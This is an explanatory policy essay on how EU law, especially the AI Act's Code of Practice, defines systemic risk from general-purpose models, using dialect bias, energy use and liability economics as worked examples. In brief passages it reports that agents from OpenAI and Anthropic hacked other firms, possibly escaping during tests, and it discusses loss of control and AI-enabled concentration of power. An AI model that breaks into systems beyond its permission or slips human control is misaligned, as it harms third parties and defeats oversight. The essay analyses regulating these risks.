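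CDT cites research on dialect prejudice finding that larger language models could be more prejudiced against African American English, even though they understood it better. The research is older than today's models, so it doesn't prove that they have the same fault. But it does show that a provider can't assume bias will disappear as a model becomes more capable, so dialect speakers would have reason to ask for a test.

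The supply-chain argument is strongest for a flaw in a single model. Hacker and colleagues describe three further kinds of systemic risk. Several models may fail together because they were trained on similar data. A model may create risk in combination with a large platform, as when the chatbot Grok produced intimate images of people without their consent on X. An institution such as a police force may also rely on a model and entrench old biases in its decisions. In the first case, each provider sees only its own model, much as each American bank looks only at its own.

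The history of finance also suggests that individual firms shouldn't be left to protect the whole system on their own. In the bank runs of the 1930s, local failures spread from bank to bank, and after the crisis of 2008 the EU set up a public body, the European Systemic Risk Board, to watch the financial system as a whole. If the analogy holds, providers should examine their own models and a public authority should look for failures that the models share. A wide duty on providers would give the authority comparable test results, but it couldn't replace the authority.

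### Harms with nobody to sue over them

The dialect speakers who missed interviews and the neighbours in Smuha's election example could not easily bring a case, but a regulator can enforce a duty without waiting for a complaint. It can ask whether the provider compared the model's scores across dialects, and demand the results. Environmental inspectors similarly check what a factory releases into a river, whether or not anyone has sued.

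A legislature can also address the lack of a plaintiff by letting public authorities or nonprofits bring cases. California's attorney general, for example, sued OpenAI in November 2026 without having to find an injured customer. But a lawsuit usually comes after the damage, and whoever brings it needs evidence. If the provider never tested the model on dialects, there may be no evidence to demand. A duty to look for harm would therefore also make lawsuits more useful.

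### What very large platforms must already assess

The EU has already imposed a duty this broad on private companies. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks at least once a year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Article 34 covers risks from how a service is designed, how it works and how people use it. Hacker and colleagues divide these risks into four categories. The examples in the table are invented.

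| Category in Article 34 | On a very large platform | From a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Sellers advertise counterfeit medicines | Sellers in hundreds of small shops use the model to write the advertisements |
| Fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination | A filter removes harmless posts in a regional dialect | Products built on the model give dialect writers lower scores |
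| Civic discourse and elections | The feed spreads a false polling date | Many chatbots give voters the same false polling date |
| Minors and public well-being | The feed keeps showing extreme diets to a 14-year-old | Companion apps encourage a 14-year-old to eat less |

Supporters can fairly ask why a company should have to assess the harms in the middle column but not those in the last, when the victims could be the same people. A small shop or companion app will never reach 45 million users, but the products built on one model may together reach many more.

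The precedent shows that a legislature can impose this kind of duty on companies as well as governments. Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, because it starts from harms rather than from the capabilities of frontier models. But the DSA never gives a general definition of systemic risk, and critics they cite worry that this leaves the meaning open to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms.

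It also matters who can read the assessments. The Commission refused to assess whether it could release X's report on its own compliance with EU digital rules, arguing that it could presume such reports to be confidential. The European Ombudsman (2026) rejected that argument in February 2026. Some platforms do publish their reports, but if the public can't read a report on risks to elections, voters have to trust the platform and the Commission to have taken the right risks seriously.

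### Whether other laws already cover these harms

The Code's drafters agreed with CDT that the optional risks were serious but considered them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA).

One way to test this answer is to follow a single flaw through several products. The general-purpose model treats writing in a regional dialect as a sign of incompetence. The recruitment tool therefore gives dialect writers lower scores. An energy supplier uses the same model to decide which complaints staff answer first, so dialect writers wait longer. A hobby forum with 30,000 members uses it to filter out "low-quality" posts, and it removes dialect writers' posts more often. None of the three companies knows about the flaw.

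The high-risk rules will apply to the recruitment tool from December 2027, but not to the complaints tool or the forum's filter, because the Act doesn't list sorting complaints or moderating a forum as high-risk uses. As CDT notes, a product's risk category doesn't depend on that of the model inside it. A company can therefore build a product on a model with systemic risk without having any risk-management duty.

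CDT argues that the rules have a gap even for high-risk products. It says Article 9 doesn't cover risks from the underlying model, since redesigning the product won't change the model. This goes too far, because the recruitment firm can still correct the scores or switch to another model. But it can't find out why the model is biased against the dialect. The Act also requires checks for bias in training data, but CDT says these bind the model's provider only if it also provides the high-risk system. The recruitment firm would then have to correct the scores without seeing the data that caused the bias.

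The employers don't fill the gap either. The Act requires some users of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, but only if they are public authorities or belong to a limited set of private organisations. An ordinary private employer that buys the recruitment tool is exempt.

Data protection law covers more products, since all three companies handle personal data. It also helps individuals in ways the high-risk rules don't. Irena could ask the employer for the data it holds about her, find the false dismissal and demand a correction. A company must also assess the impact of its data use beforehand if that use is likely to put people's rights at high risk. But Irena first has to suspect something, and the dialect writer who asks for her file may find nothing obviously wrong with her score of 61, because she can't see that equally good letters in the standard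 language got 68.

It is less clear how the law applies to the model itself. In a December 2024 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities said that a model falls outside the GDPR if it is anonymous, which they would judge case by case. They suggested measures that could make a model anonymous but did not prescribe any. CDT thinks the Code could have turned these suggestions into common practice. But even if a provider removed all personal data from its model, the model could still mark down dialect speakers.

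The DSA would cover a very large platform that used the model in its feed or moderation. Its systemic-risk duty would not apply to the forum, which has too few users, or to the energy supplier, which doesn't run a platform of that kind. The model's provider would have the duty only if it also ran a platform or search engine large enough to qualify. Even then, it would have to assess the risks of that service, not look for flaws that other companies inherit. When Grok produced the images on X, the DSA applied because X is a very large platform. If a small app licensed the same model, its users could make the same images, and nobody would have a duty under Article 34 to assess the systemic risk.

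The DMA adds the least. It aims to keep markets open and fair by regulating "gatekeepers", companies that control important services such as app stores, search engines and operating systems. Only some companies that make general-purpose models are gatekeepers. The DMA also contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights, as CDT points out, so a gatekeeper could comply fully even if its model marked down dialects.

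Under the four laws together, the recruitment firm will have a duty to look for the flaw, starting a year from now. The energy supplier and the forum may have to study how they use personal data, but they wouldn't necessarily compare dialects. Nobody has to look for the flaw in the model itself. Discrimination law might help some of the victims, but it applies to whoever treats them unfairly, and a regional dialect is often not a protected trait. The drafters' answer is therefore right about many individual harms but mostly wrong about flaws in the model that spread through ordinary products.

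### Duplication, cost and what a provider can know

Opponents of a wide scope still have good replies, one of which is that it would duplicate duties. A large company that runs a platform, makes a model and sells high-risk software would have to assess discrimination under the DSA, the AI Act's rules on models, Article 9 and data protection law. Hacker and colleagues report that critics worry such overlapping duties could produce conflicting assessments and hold back innovation.

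EU lawmakers anticipated part of this problem. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, a very large platform that builds a model into its service is presumed to meet the matching duties on models through its work under the DSA, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. Legislators could extend this idea so that the recruitment firm could rely on the provider's dialect tests and check only what it had changed. One good test by the provider might well replace dozens of poor ones further down the supply chain, at least among firms that have to test anyway.

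The cost depends on what the provider has to test. As a rough example, suppose it tests 20 languages, with 15 dialects each, across 40 common uses, from job applications to complaints. That makes 12,000 combinations. Running 1,000 examples of each at one cent apiece would cost €120,000 in computing, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models. But the provider would also need speakers of all 300 dialects who can judge whether two of the model's letters are equally good, which would be slow and expensive. Dialect is also only one possible ground of discrimination, so the provider would have to choose which groups to test first and leave others for later.

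The hardest objection to answer is that providers don't know how their customers use the model. Marking down dialect may be correct in an app that teaches people to write the standard language but unfair in a recruitment tool, even though the model behaves the same way in both. Hacker and colleagues cite critics who object that the AI Act places systemic risk at the level of the model, while many harms arise only in a finished product. Customers may also have good reasons, such as confidentiality, not to tell the provider what they are building.

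Companies that build on a model also lack information that its provider has. CDT complained that the draft Code required providers to record how they looked for bias in their data but not to share this with those companies. On CDT's reading, the draft did little to combine the provider's knowledge of the model with its customers' knowledge of their products. If providers want to rely on their distance from users, they should at least have to pass on what they know.

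It is reasonable to hold a provider responsible for how its model treats different groups in common tasks, because the provider can test that without knowing every customer. It is much less able to predict whether patients will become less candid with their doctors, or whether a country's employers will end up hiring the same kind of person, because those effects depend on what millions of people do after the model answers. The supply-chain argument is therefore a strong reason to require providers to look for group harm, but only a weak reason to require them to predict how a society will change.

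Making the provider do so anyway would also give it and the officials who supervise it considerable political power, because someone has to decide what counts as damage to public debate. The legal scholar Palumbo, one of the critics Hacker and colleagues discuss, raises constitutional concerns about how much discretion such a vague term delegates, and to whom. American opponents of a duty to protect elections have much the same worry. A narrower rule could require providers to test whether their models give false polling dates, which few people would consider a matter of political opinion.

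### Energy use as a test case

Environmental damage seems to fit the widest scope well because it has no single victim and builds up from billions of small uses. CDT objected that the draft Code omitted environmental risks, even though the 2025 International AI Safety Report treated them as systemic. According to *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), the European Parliament had wanted stronger climate provisions in the AI Act, but negotiators weakened them, particularly on risk assessments and the energy models use to answer questions.

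The duty that survived for general-purpose models is mainly to keep records. Annex XI of the Act requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, as Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* explains, but not to reduce it. The Code of Practice then appeared to exempt providers in some cases where data was missing. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman in October 2025 that this exemption contradicted the law and made the duty unenforceable.

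The Commission had told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it to match the Act. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudswoman, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*). She asked the Commission to explain why it thought it had no power to assess individual parts of the Code (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). She closed the inquiry on 8 October and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives for energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). An ombudsman can't order the Commission to do anything, so the practical effect depends on what the Commission does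 next.

The dispute is instructive because energy is much easier to measure than trust or equality. A provider that rents its computing power may not have meter readings, but the Act accepts estimates. If training took 90 days on 20,000 chips, and each chip with its share of the server drew one kilowatt, the chips used about 43 gigawatt-hours, or about 52 with a fifth added for cooling. That estimate could be well off and still be far more useful than no figure. If providers can get an exemption from reporting a figure like this, it is hard to be optimistic about a duty to estimate damage to democracy.

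*Beyond the Energy Efficiency Directive* argues that little is known about AI's environmental footprint because technology companies restrict data and because change is rapid. The Commission has procured a study on how to measure energy use in training and everyday operation, and the results may support an energy and emissions label for AI.

Other laws cover some of this damage. In May 2026, a Commission spokesperson said that data centres already accounted for about 3% of electricity demand and that the Commission was drafting an act on their energy efficiency, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says development of AI, cloud computing and digital infrastructures*. In September, the Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). The same month, Hale (2026) reported in *The EU will force data centers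 to disclose how much water* on plans to make data centres disclose their energy and water use.

These rules apply to data centres, not models. One building may run dozens of models, and one model may run in buildings on three continents, so a customer can't work out from a building's total which model wastes electricity. The total doesn't show the effect of the provider's choices either. If a provider's model gives a billion answers a day, a change that adds one watt-hour to each answer uses about as much extra electricity in a year as 100,000 European homes consume.

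But emissions do the same damage whichever model used the electricity. The EU already caps emissions from its power stations, and a local authority can limit how much water a data centre takes from a river. These rules limit the damage whoever causes it, and they don't require a provider to predict anything. There is no similar cap on discrimination that would catch the flaw in the energy supplier's complaints tool. The case for counting environmental harm in a provider's risk assessment is therefore weaker than the case for counting bias, except where the electricity comes from countries with no such limits. The case for making providers publish their energy figures is much stronger, because customers need those figures to choose an efficient model.

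## What the EU Code of Practice requires of the most capable models

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic risk". The definition includes harm to fundamental rights and to society, as supporters of the widest scope want. But it also ties each risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which brings it closer to the American catastrophe laws. Most large providers rely on a voluntary Code of Practice to work out what the duty involves, and its drafters changed their minds about discrimination while writing it.

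### The definition, clause by clause

Article 55 of the Act requires these providers to test their models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. They must also report serious incidents, protect the model and its hardware from intruders, and assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, sale or use. How much work this involves depends on how Article 3(65) defines systemic risk. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, reproduces that definition in full.

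A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as models improve, and a model at the frontier in 2024 may be ordinary two years later. The training threshold of 10^25 operations, by contrast, is fixed until the Commission changes it.

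The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". This wording is an odd fit for a risk such as a pandemic, perhaps because the EU passed the Act mainly under its power to regulate the single market. The EU's definition of systemic risk in finance, which Hacker and colleagues quote, similarly mentions serious consequences for "the internal market and the real economy". But that definition depends only on what a disruption could do, regardless of how advanced the bank that caused it is.

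Under the Act, the impact can be significant because of "reach", or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Despite the "or", reach alone is not enough for a systemic risk, because the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. A model that thousands of companies use without hurting anybody therefore poses no systemic risk.

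Finally, the effects must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the provider to the companies that build on its model and on to their customers. A flaw that makes the model mark down dialect speakers spreads this way when 50 firms build recruitment tools on it. The clause fits less well when a terrorist asks a chatbot for help with a virus, because the virus spreads through people, not products, although every product built on the model might give the same help. The Code's drafters kept weapons on their main list in every version, so they can't have read this clause very strictly.

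### Two readings of "specific"

The drafters were much stricter about the word "specific". On the narrow reading, a risk counts only if frontier capabilities cause it. Suppose a provider's new model marks down dialect speakers as much as its models did three years ago. The new model's advanced capabilities didn't create the problem, so the provider may leave it out of the assessment. On the broad reading, the provider has to include it, because the model's reach counts too.

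The best argument for the narrow reading is that lawmakers could have left out the word "specific" if every large-scale risk from a frontier model counted. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter take this view in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They call the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition and ask the Commission to say that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

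They also had a practical reason. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the training threshold within a few years. They feared that the duties would then fall on many companies far from the frontier. But the Commission could limit the number of providers by raising the threshold, and still require the few remaining companies to test for discrimination.

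Supporters of the broad reading rely on the rest of the Act. CDT, the civil rights group, points out that under the Act, systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Providers must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. And the Commission can write its own rules if it thinks a technical standard neglects those rights. CDT finds it perplexing that a standard could fail for this reason while a Code with the same gap would be acceptable.

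Article 51 may provide an even better argument against the narrow reading. It lets the Commission place a model under the duties because its impact is equivalent to that of a model with high-impact capabilities. For example, the Commission might designate a modest model because most European hospitals rely on it, and its provider would then have to assess systemic risks. On the narrow reading, it is hard to see what those risks would be, since the model has no frontier capabilities to cause them.

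The narrow reading also works badly for weapons. If a free, downloadable model a year behind the frontier gives a would-be attacker as much help as the newest one, the risk is no longer specific to the frontier. A strict reader would then have to exclude that risk just as the help became available to everybody. The Code avoids this result by requiring all signatories to assess the risk from weapons anyway.

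A middle reading would count a risk if frontier capabilities make it substantially worse. Employers have good reason not to let a weak model choose whom to interview, but they start to trust a model once it can read 10,000 applications without help. A bias that used to affect a few form letters then affects who gets a job, so greater capability extends the reach of the bias. CDT adds that capability may also worsen the bias itself, citing the research on dialect prejudice. The middle reading would still exclude some risks, such as bias in spell-checking, because much weaker models are used just as widely for that task. "Made worse by" is a loose reading of "specific to", but it fits the rest of the Act better than the narrow reading does. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question definitively.

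### How discrimination left the main list

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the Code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, according to the European Policy Centre brief *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025). Successive versions of the Code treated discrimination very differently.

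| Version | Risks that every signatory had to assess | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | On the main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence, weapons, loss of human oversight, manipulation, discrimination | On the main list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | Optional |
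| Final Code, July 2025 | Cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | An example to draw on when looking for further risks |

The second draft kept discrimination on the main list, although Torchio and Goodger write that it had already made discrimination optional. The entry, which came close to describing the recruitment tool, mentioned high-stakes automated decisions and developers who build products on a model and so pass "illegal discriminatory patterns" on to many other systems. But it covered only illegal discrimination, so it might not have covered a bias against a regional dialect. Privacy, child sexual abuse material and the environment were on a separate list of risks that signatories only had to consider.

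The second draft also explained that the drafters had chosen the main risks by asking, among other things, whether each was specific to high-impact capabilities, how fast it could do damage, whether the damage was reversible and whether a model's provider could assess the risk. So the drafters had already considered the word "specific" in December and still put discrimination on the main list, though they removed it three months later.

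The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights in an appendix of risks "for potential consideration". It committed signatories to "selecting" the systemic risks that were significant enough to assess further. CDT objected that the draft not only made the fundamental-rights risks optional but also gave providers a reason to leave them out, by telling providers to select such a risk only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities. Independent assessors wouldn't have corrected an omission, because they only had to examine the risks that the provider had selected.

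On 25 March 2025, politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission to express "great concern". Soon afterwards, 16 organisations and individuals, including ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT's European branch, sent their own letter to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. In that letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, they disputed three arguments for the change.

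One argument was that companies would find it easier to comply if the Code resembled the safety frameworks they already had. According to the letter, nearly all of those frameworks neglected human rights, so a Code modeled on them would too. Another argument was that harm to rights arises in finished products, so the makers of those products should deal with it. According to the letter, a model's training and later adjustments also create such risks, and the Act makes the model's provider responsible for them regardless of other companies' duties. The Ada Lovelace Institute has compared models to car engines, which regulators hold to safety standards so that they don't have to certify every car separately.

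The remaining argument was the narrow reading itself, which the signatories reject, noting that the Act's negotiators do too. The negotiators' recollection is useful evidence of what they intended, but courts interpret the text that the Parliament and the member states adopted, which includes the word "specific".

Other critics disagreed with each other. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, objected to the main list in its comments, *EU AI Act*, and wanted companies to focus on more immediate concerns than the state of technology years from now. Torchio and Goodger report that some experts thought the Code stretched the Act too far, and that industry and the US administration pushed for weaker rules. The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, compromised by keeping the third draft's four main risks but requiring signatories to look for others.

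### How a provider identifies its risks

The final Code calls the four main risks "specified systemic risks", and each has a definition:

- **Weapons:** the model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to design or obtain.
- **Loss of control:** humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
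- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The word "strategic" limits harmful manipulation to planned acts, such as a political group using a model to deceive millions of voters with personalised messages. If many chatbots give voters the same wrong polling date because of a model error, nobody has planned it, and the provider would have to identify the risk in another way.

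Under Measure 2.1, the provider first lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. For this list, signatories "will draw upon" examples in the Code, which include non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes, economic security and the concentration of power. The provider must also take into account what it knows about similar models and past incidents, and anything relevant that the Commission's AI Office has told it.

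The provider then examines each risk on the list. The Code names three "essential characteristics", which come directly from Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain. Six further characteristics are only "contributing", including whether the harm would happen quickly, whether it would be hard to reverse, and whether the risk grows with the model's reach.

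The Code thus treats being "specific" as essential and reach as an extra. This favours the narrow reading, although the Code doesn't define "specific" any further and directs signatories to the Act's definition to resolve doubts about the list. A signatory can therefore follow the broad reading without breaking the Code.

The provider also has to consider possible sources of risk. The Code lists "discriminatory bias" as a model tendency that may cause systemic risk, and it also lists the number of businesses and people who use the model as a source. The provider must therefore consider discrimination both when it writes its list and when it looks for sources, but it may still conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk.

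### Whether Measure 4.1 asks the same for every identified risk

The final Code still distinguishes between systemic risks at the identification stage, where four are included automatically and the others have to qualify. After that, it treats them almost the same way. Torchio and Goodger, who welcome the Code because they think it no longer distinguishes between systemic risks, are therefore only partly right.

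A provider follows the same steps for every risk it identifies, whether or not the risk is one of the four. The provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers outside information, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It may go ahead with the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then assess the risks again.

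The main difference is in Measure 4.1, which covers how a provider decides what risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, the provider must define "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of danger described in terms of what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached. A tier for biological weapons might be that the model can guide a person with a biology degree through every step of making a known pathogen.

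For any other identified risk, the provider may use "other appropriate" criteria if tiers don't suit it. This is sensible for discrimination, because a model's bias is a tendency rather than a capability, so tiers based on what the model can do fit it poorly. But the Code doesn't expressly require these other criteria to be measurable, so a provider could comply with a vague promise to keep bias low, though not with a vague promise about pathogens.

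A careful provider could do much better, for example by adopting the four-fifths rule as its limit. Suppose it tests the model on 1,000 applications from dialect writers and 1,000 from equally qualified standard-language writers. The model recommends 470 of the dialect writers and 560 of the others, a ratio of 84%.

The model seems to pass, but Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty. With samples of this size, the true ratio could plausibly lie between 77% and 92%. If the test used 10,000 applications from each group and produced the same rates, the range would shrink to between 82% and 86%, and the provider could have some confidence that the model had met the limit. The provider would still need to allow for the chance that real applications differ from the test ones.

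A provider that identifies discrimination as a systemic risk has to do almost everything it does for biological weapons, including deciding under Measure 4.1 whether the risk is bad enough to stop a release. This gives the provider a strong incentive not to identify discrimination as a systemic risk.

### Discrimination and the concentration of power

Large-scale discrimination easily qualifies for the provider's initial list because it is a risk to fundamental rights and the Code names it. It also spreads through the value chain more readily than most risks. If one model helps thousands of employers and banks make decisions, the effect on the EU market is probably significant too. Whether discrimination stays on the list then depends on how the provider reads "specific". Under the narrow reading, a provider can remove it by writing that older models show the same bias.

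The provider would still have to respond to discrimination after it happened. Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious incident to the AI Office within 15 days of learning that its model led, or probably led, to a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. If a court found that a bank's software had illegally turned down thousands of women, and the bias came from the model, the provider would have to report the breach, investigate the cause and consider what the breach meant for its risk assessment. It would have these duties even though it had never been obliged to look for the discrimination, but only once somebody had discovered it.

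Concentration of power has the opposite problem. Suppose a defence minister wants to stay in office after losing an election. In the past he would have needed thousands of soldiers, clerks and police officers to obey him, and many might have refused. If AI agents can do most of their work, he needs far fewer people. A weak model couldn't do that work, so the risk is specific to advanced capabilities even on the narrow reading. It is also a risk to society as a whole, and a coup would certainly affect the market.

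The clause about the value chain is harder to satisfy. The danger of a coup comes from one person having the capability and using it, perhaps with a copy of the model that nobody else can buy, so it doesn't spread to the customers of a company that builds a customer service tool on the model. Other forms of concentrated power fit the clause better. If most of Europe's banks, newspapers and ministries came to depend on one provider's model, the provider could influence all of them through the value chain by changing the model.

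| Essential characteristic | Large-scale discrimination | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | No on the narrow reading, yes on the broad one | Yes, if only an advanced model can replace the people who might refuse |
| Significant impact on the EU market | Yes, if many employers or banks use the model | Yes |
| Can spread at scale across the value chain | Yes | Clearly for dependence on one provider, doubtful for a coup |

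None of the four specified risks completely fills this gap. Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct a model, but the minister can direct his agents. Cyber offence and manipulation would cover some of the methods he might use, but not the basic danger that he no longer needs anyone's consent.

Providers also have a conflict of interest when they assess the risk of concentrated power, because they may be the ones who gain it, whereas with discrimination they are usually careless at worst. A provider that uses its best model to speed up its own research would have to decide whether its growing lead over others is acceptable. The Code requires independent outside evaluators in many cases, and it bars a senior person who checks the risk work from also running research or product development. Those rules help against wishful thinking but would do less against a board that wants the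 power.

Capability tiers might work better for concentration of power than for discrimination. A provider could define a tier by whether its model can run a ministry's routine work for a month without staff, and test this in a simulation. Before a model reached that tier, the provider could limit who may give it orders and keep logs that outsiders can inspect. The test would provide little evidence about whether anyone intends to misuse the model, but tests for biological weapons have the same limitation.

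### What companies assess and publish

Before the Code existed, companies mostly decided for themselves which risks to manage. The civil society letter says that all but one of the industry frameworks the drafters cited failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. It names Meta and Google among the companies whose frameworks omitted bias and discrimination.

The frameworks also differed on the risks that companies must now assess. In the versions in force in autumn 2025, Google's had thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and a section on models that might undermine human control. OpenAI's tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but had dropped persuasion that April. Anthropic's had formal thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, and listed cyberattacks as a capability to watch. None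 of the three set a level of discrimination at which the company would hold back a model. Companies revise these documents often, so the current versions may differ.

OpenAI and Anthropic did include results from tests for stereotyping bias in the reports they published with some models in 2025. But a test result in a report constrains a company less than a limit in a framework, because the company can report a worse bias score and still release the model.

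Testing for catastrophic risks was patchy too. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioterrorism. It also says that almost no companies had defined how much risk was acceptable. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* counts it as progress that the Code specifies four risks, because companies can no longer leave one out.

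Outsiders can't easily check how much has changed. Signatories must give the AI Office a full report on each model, including how they looked for risks of the five types. The public gets only a summary, without sensitive commercial details, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises this limit, and CDT made the same complaint about the third draft because an earlier version had encouraged companies to publish. If a public summary doesn't mention discrimination, a reader can't tell whether the provider gave the AI Office a good reason for leaving it out or barely considered it.

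The AI Office may also see the report late. A provider must submit it by the time the model goes on the market, but can sometimes take another 15 business days if it sends an interim version. Torchio and Goodger want regulators to receive interim reports before release, because finding a dangerous capability afterwards may be too late.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the Act is binding. CSET writes that regulators will presume that signatories comply with the Act, but Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office also promised signatories a grace period for the first year, which ended in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

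OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic supported the Code, while Meta refused to sign it. Meta's duty comes directly from the Act, which has no list of four risks. Meta can't rely on the Code to show that it has met this duty, but it hasn't promised to consider the five types of risk or draw on the Code's examples. The meaning of "specific" matters even more for a company in this position.

The reported inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents hacked other firms, are unlikely to settle that meaning, because agents that break into computers without permission raise the risks of cyber offence and loss of control, which both readings cover. The Commission can also ask whether the companies reported the incidents on time. Under the Code, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved.

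The companies' best defence is probably that the Act excludes models still in research or development, so the duties may not cover an agent that escapes during a test. Lawyers disagree about this, but Article 55 expressly mentions risks from a model's "development", and signatories have promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The defence is also much weaker if the model was already on sale when the company tested it.

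A case about discrimination would require interpreting the definition. The Commission could ask a provider for its report, find that the provider had removed discrimination from its list as "not specific", and either accept this or take action. The provider could then challenge the decision in court.

It would be quicker for the Commission to publish guidelines saying that a risk counts as systemic if advanced capabilities make it substantially worse. In a note in the Code's second draft, the AI Office said that systemic risk must mean the same thing for all providers, whether or not they sign the Code, and that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines. Guidelines wouldn't bind the courts, but every provider, including Meta, would know what the Commission expected.

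Checking the resulting assessments would require staff, and the chairs of the safety chapter recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. Torchio and Goodger put the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute at 250, though it has no law to enforce. A regulator short of experts will probably begin with the four specified risks, because every signatory has already agreed to assess them and the Commission doesn't first have to show that they are in scope.

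## Do a company's own losses track the harm it does to others?

The case for a provider-centred scope depends on a company losing money when it harms outsiders. If that always happened, the dispute over scope would hardly matter, because a company protecting its own finances would also protect everyone else. Economists who study liability worked out decades ago when companies avoid such losses, and there have since been some real cases in the AI industry.

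### What harm costs the company that causes it

Suppose a company's product has some chance each year, p, of doing damage worth H to other people. The expected harm to them is p × H. The company's own expected loss is

p × min(qH + F, A)

Here q is the share of the damage the company must compensate, F is what it loses in fines and departing customers, and A is the most it can pay, including from insurance. "Min" means the smaller of the two amounts.

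The share q is often small, because victims have to notice the damage, trace it to the company and then win compensation. If they notice half of the damage, trace 40% of what they notice and win compensation for half of what they trace, q is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, name the two ways liability fails. A "disappearing defendant" is never brought to court, which makes q low. A "judgment proof" defendant can't pay the damages, meaning A is less than the amount owed.

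Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when people can cause more harm than their assets could pay for. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that would cost her $100,000 in damages exactly like one that would cost $30,000, since she loses everything either way. She will therefore take too little care, and she may take up a dangerous activity that she would avoid if she had to pay for all the harm. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spends too little on making it safe.

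In his model, the best amount to spend on care is the x that minimises x + p(x) × H, where p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending. Another euro is worth spending as long as it cuts the expected harm by more than a euro. A company that must pay for every accident it causes, but has assets of only A, minimises x + p(x) × A instead (if it doesn't mind risk as such). It therefore spends less on care, and nothing if A is low enough.

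Fines and lost customers can also make a company's losses larger than the harm it does to others. When the appointment assistant revealed to a journalist that a patient had a dental check-up on Tuesday, the firm lost far more than the patient did. So a company protecting its own interests may spend too much on preventing embarrassment and too little on preventing harm.

### Three invented cases

In each of these cases, the company can pay to remove a risk completely. Under a provider-centred scope, it pays if this costs less than its own expected loss. Under a scope that counts harm to others, it pays if this costs less than the expected harm. (Article 9 of the AI Act doesn't compare costs in this way, but the comparison shows where the two scopes lead to different decisions.)

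Suppose a company stores the chat histories of 200,000 customers, and each year there is a 10% chance that thieves copy them. A breach would do €100 of harm to the average customer, or €20 million in total. EU law makes companies tell people about serious breaches, so the victims would know whom to blame. The company would pay €14 million in compensation and lose another €4 million in fines and business. Better encryption costs €1 million a year, and the company would buy it under either scope.

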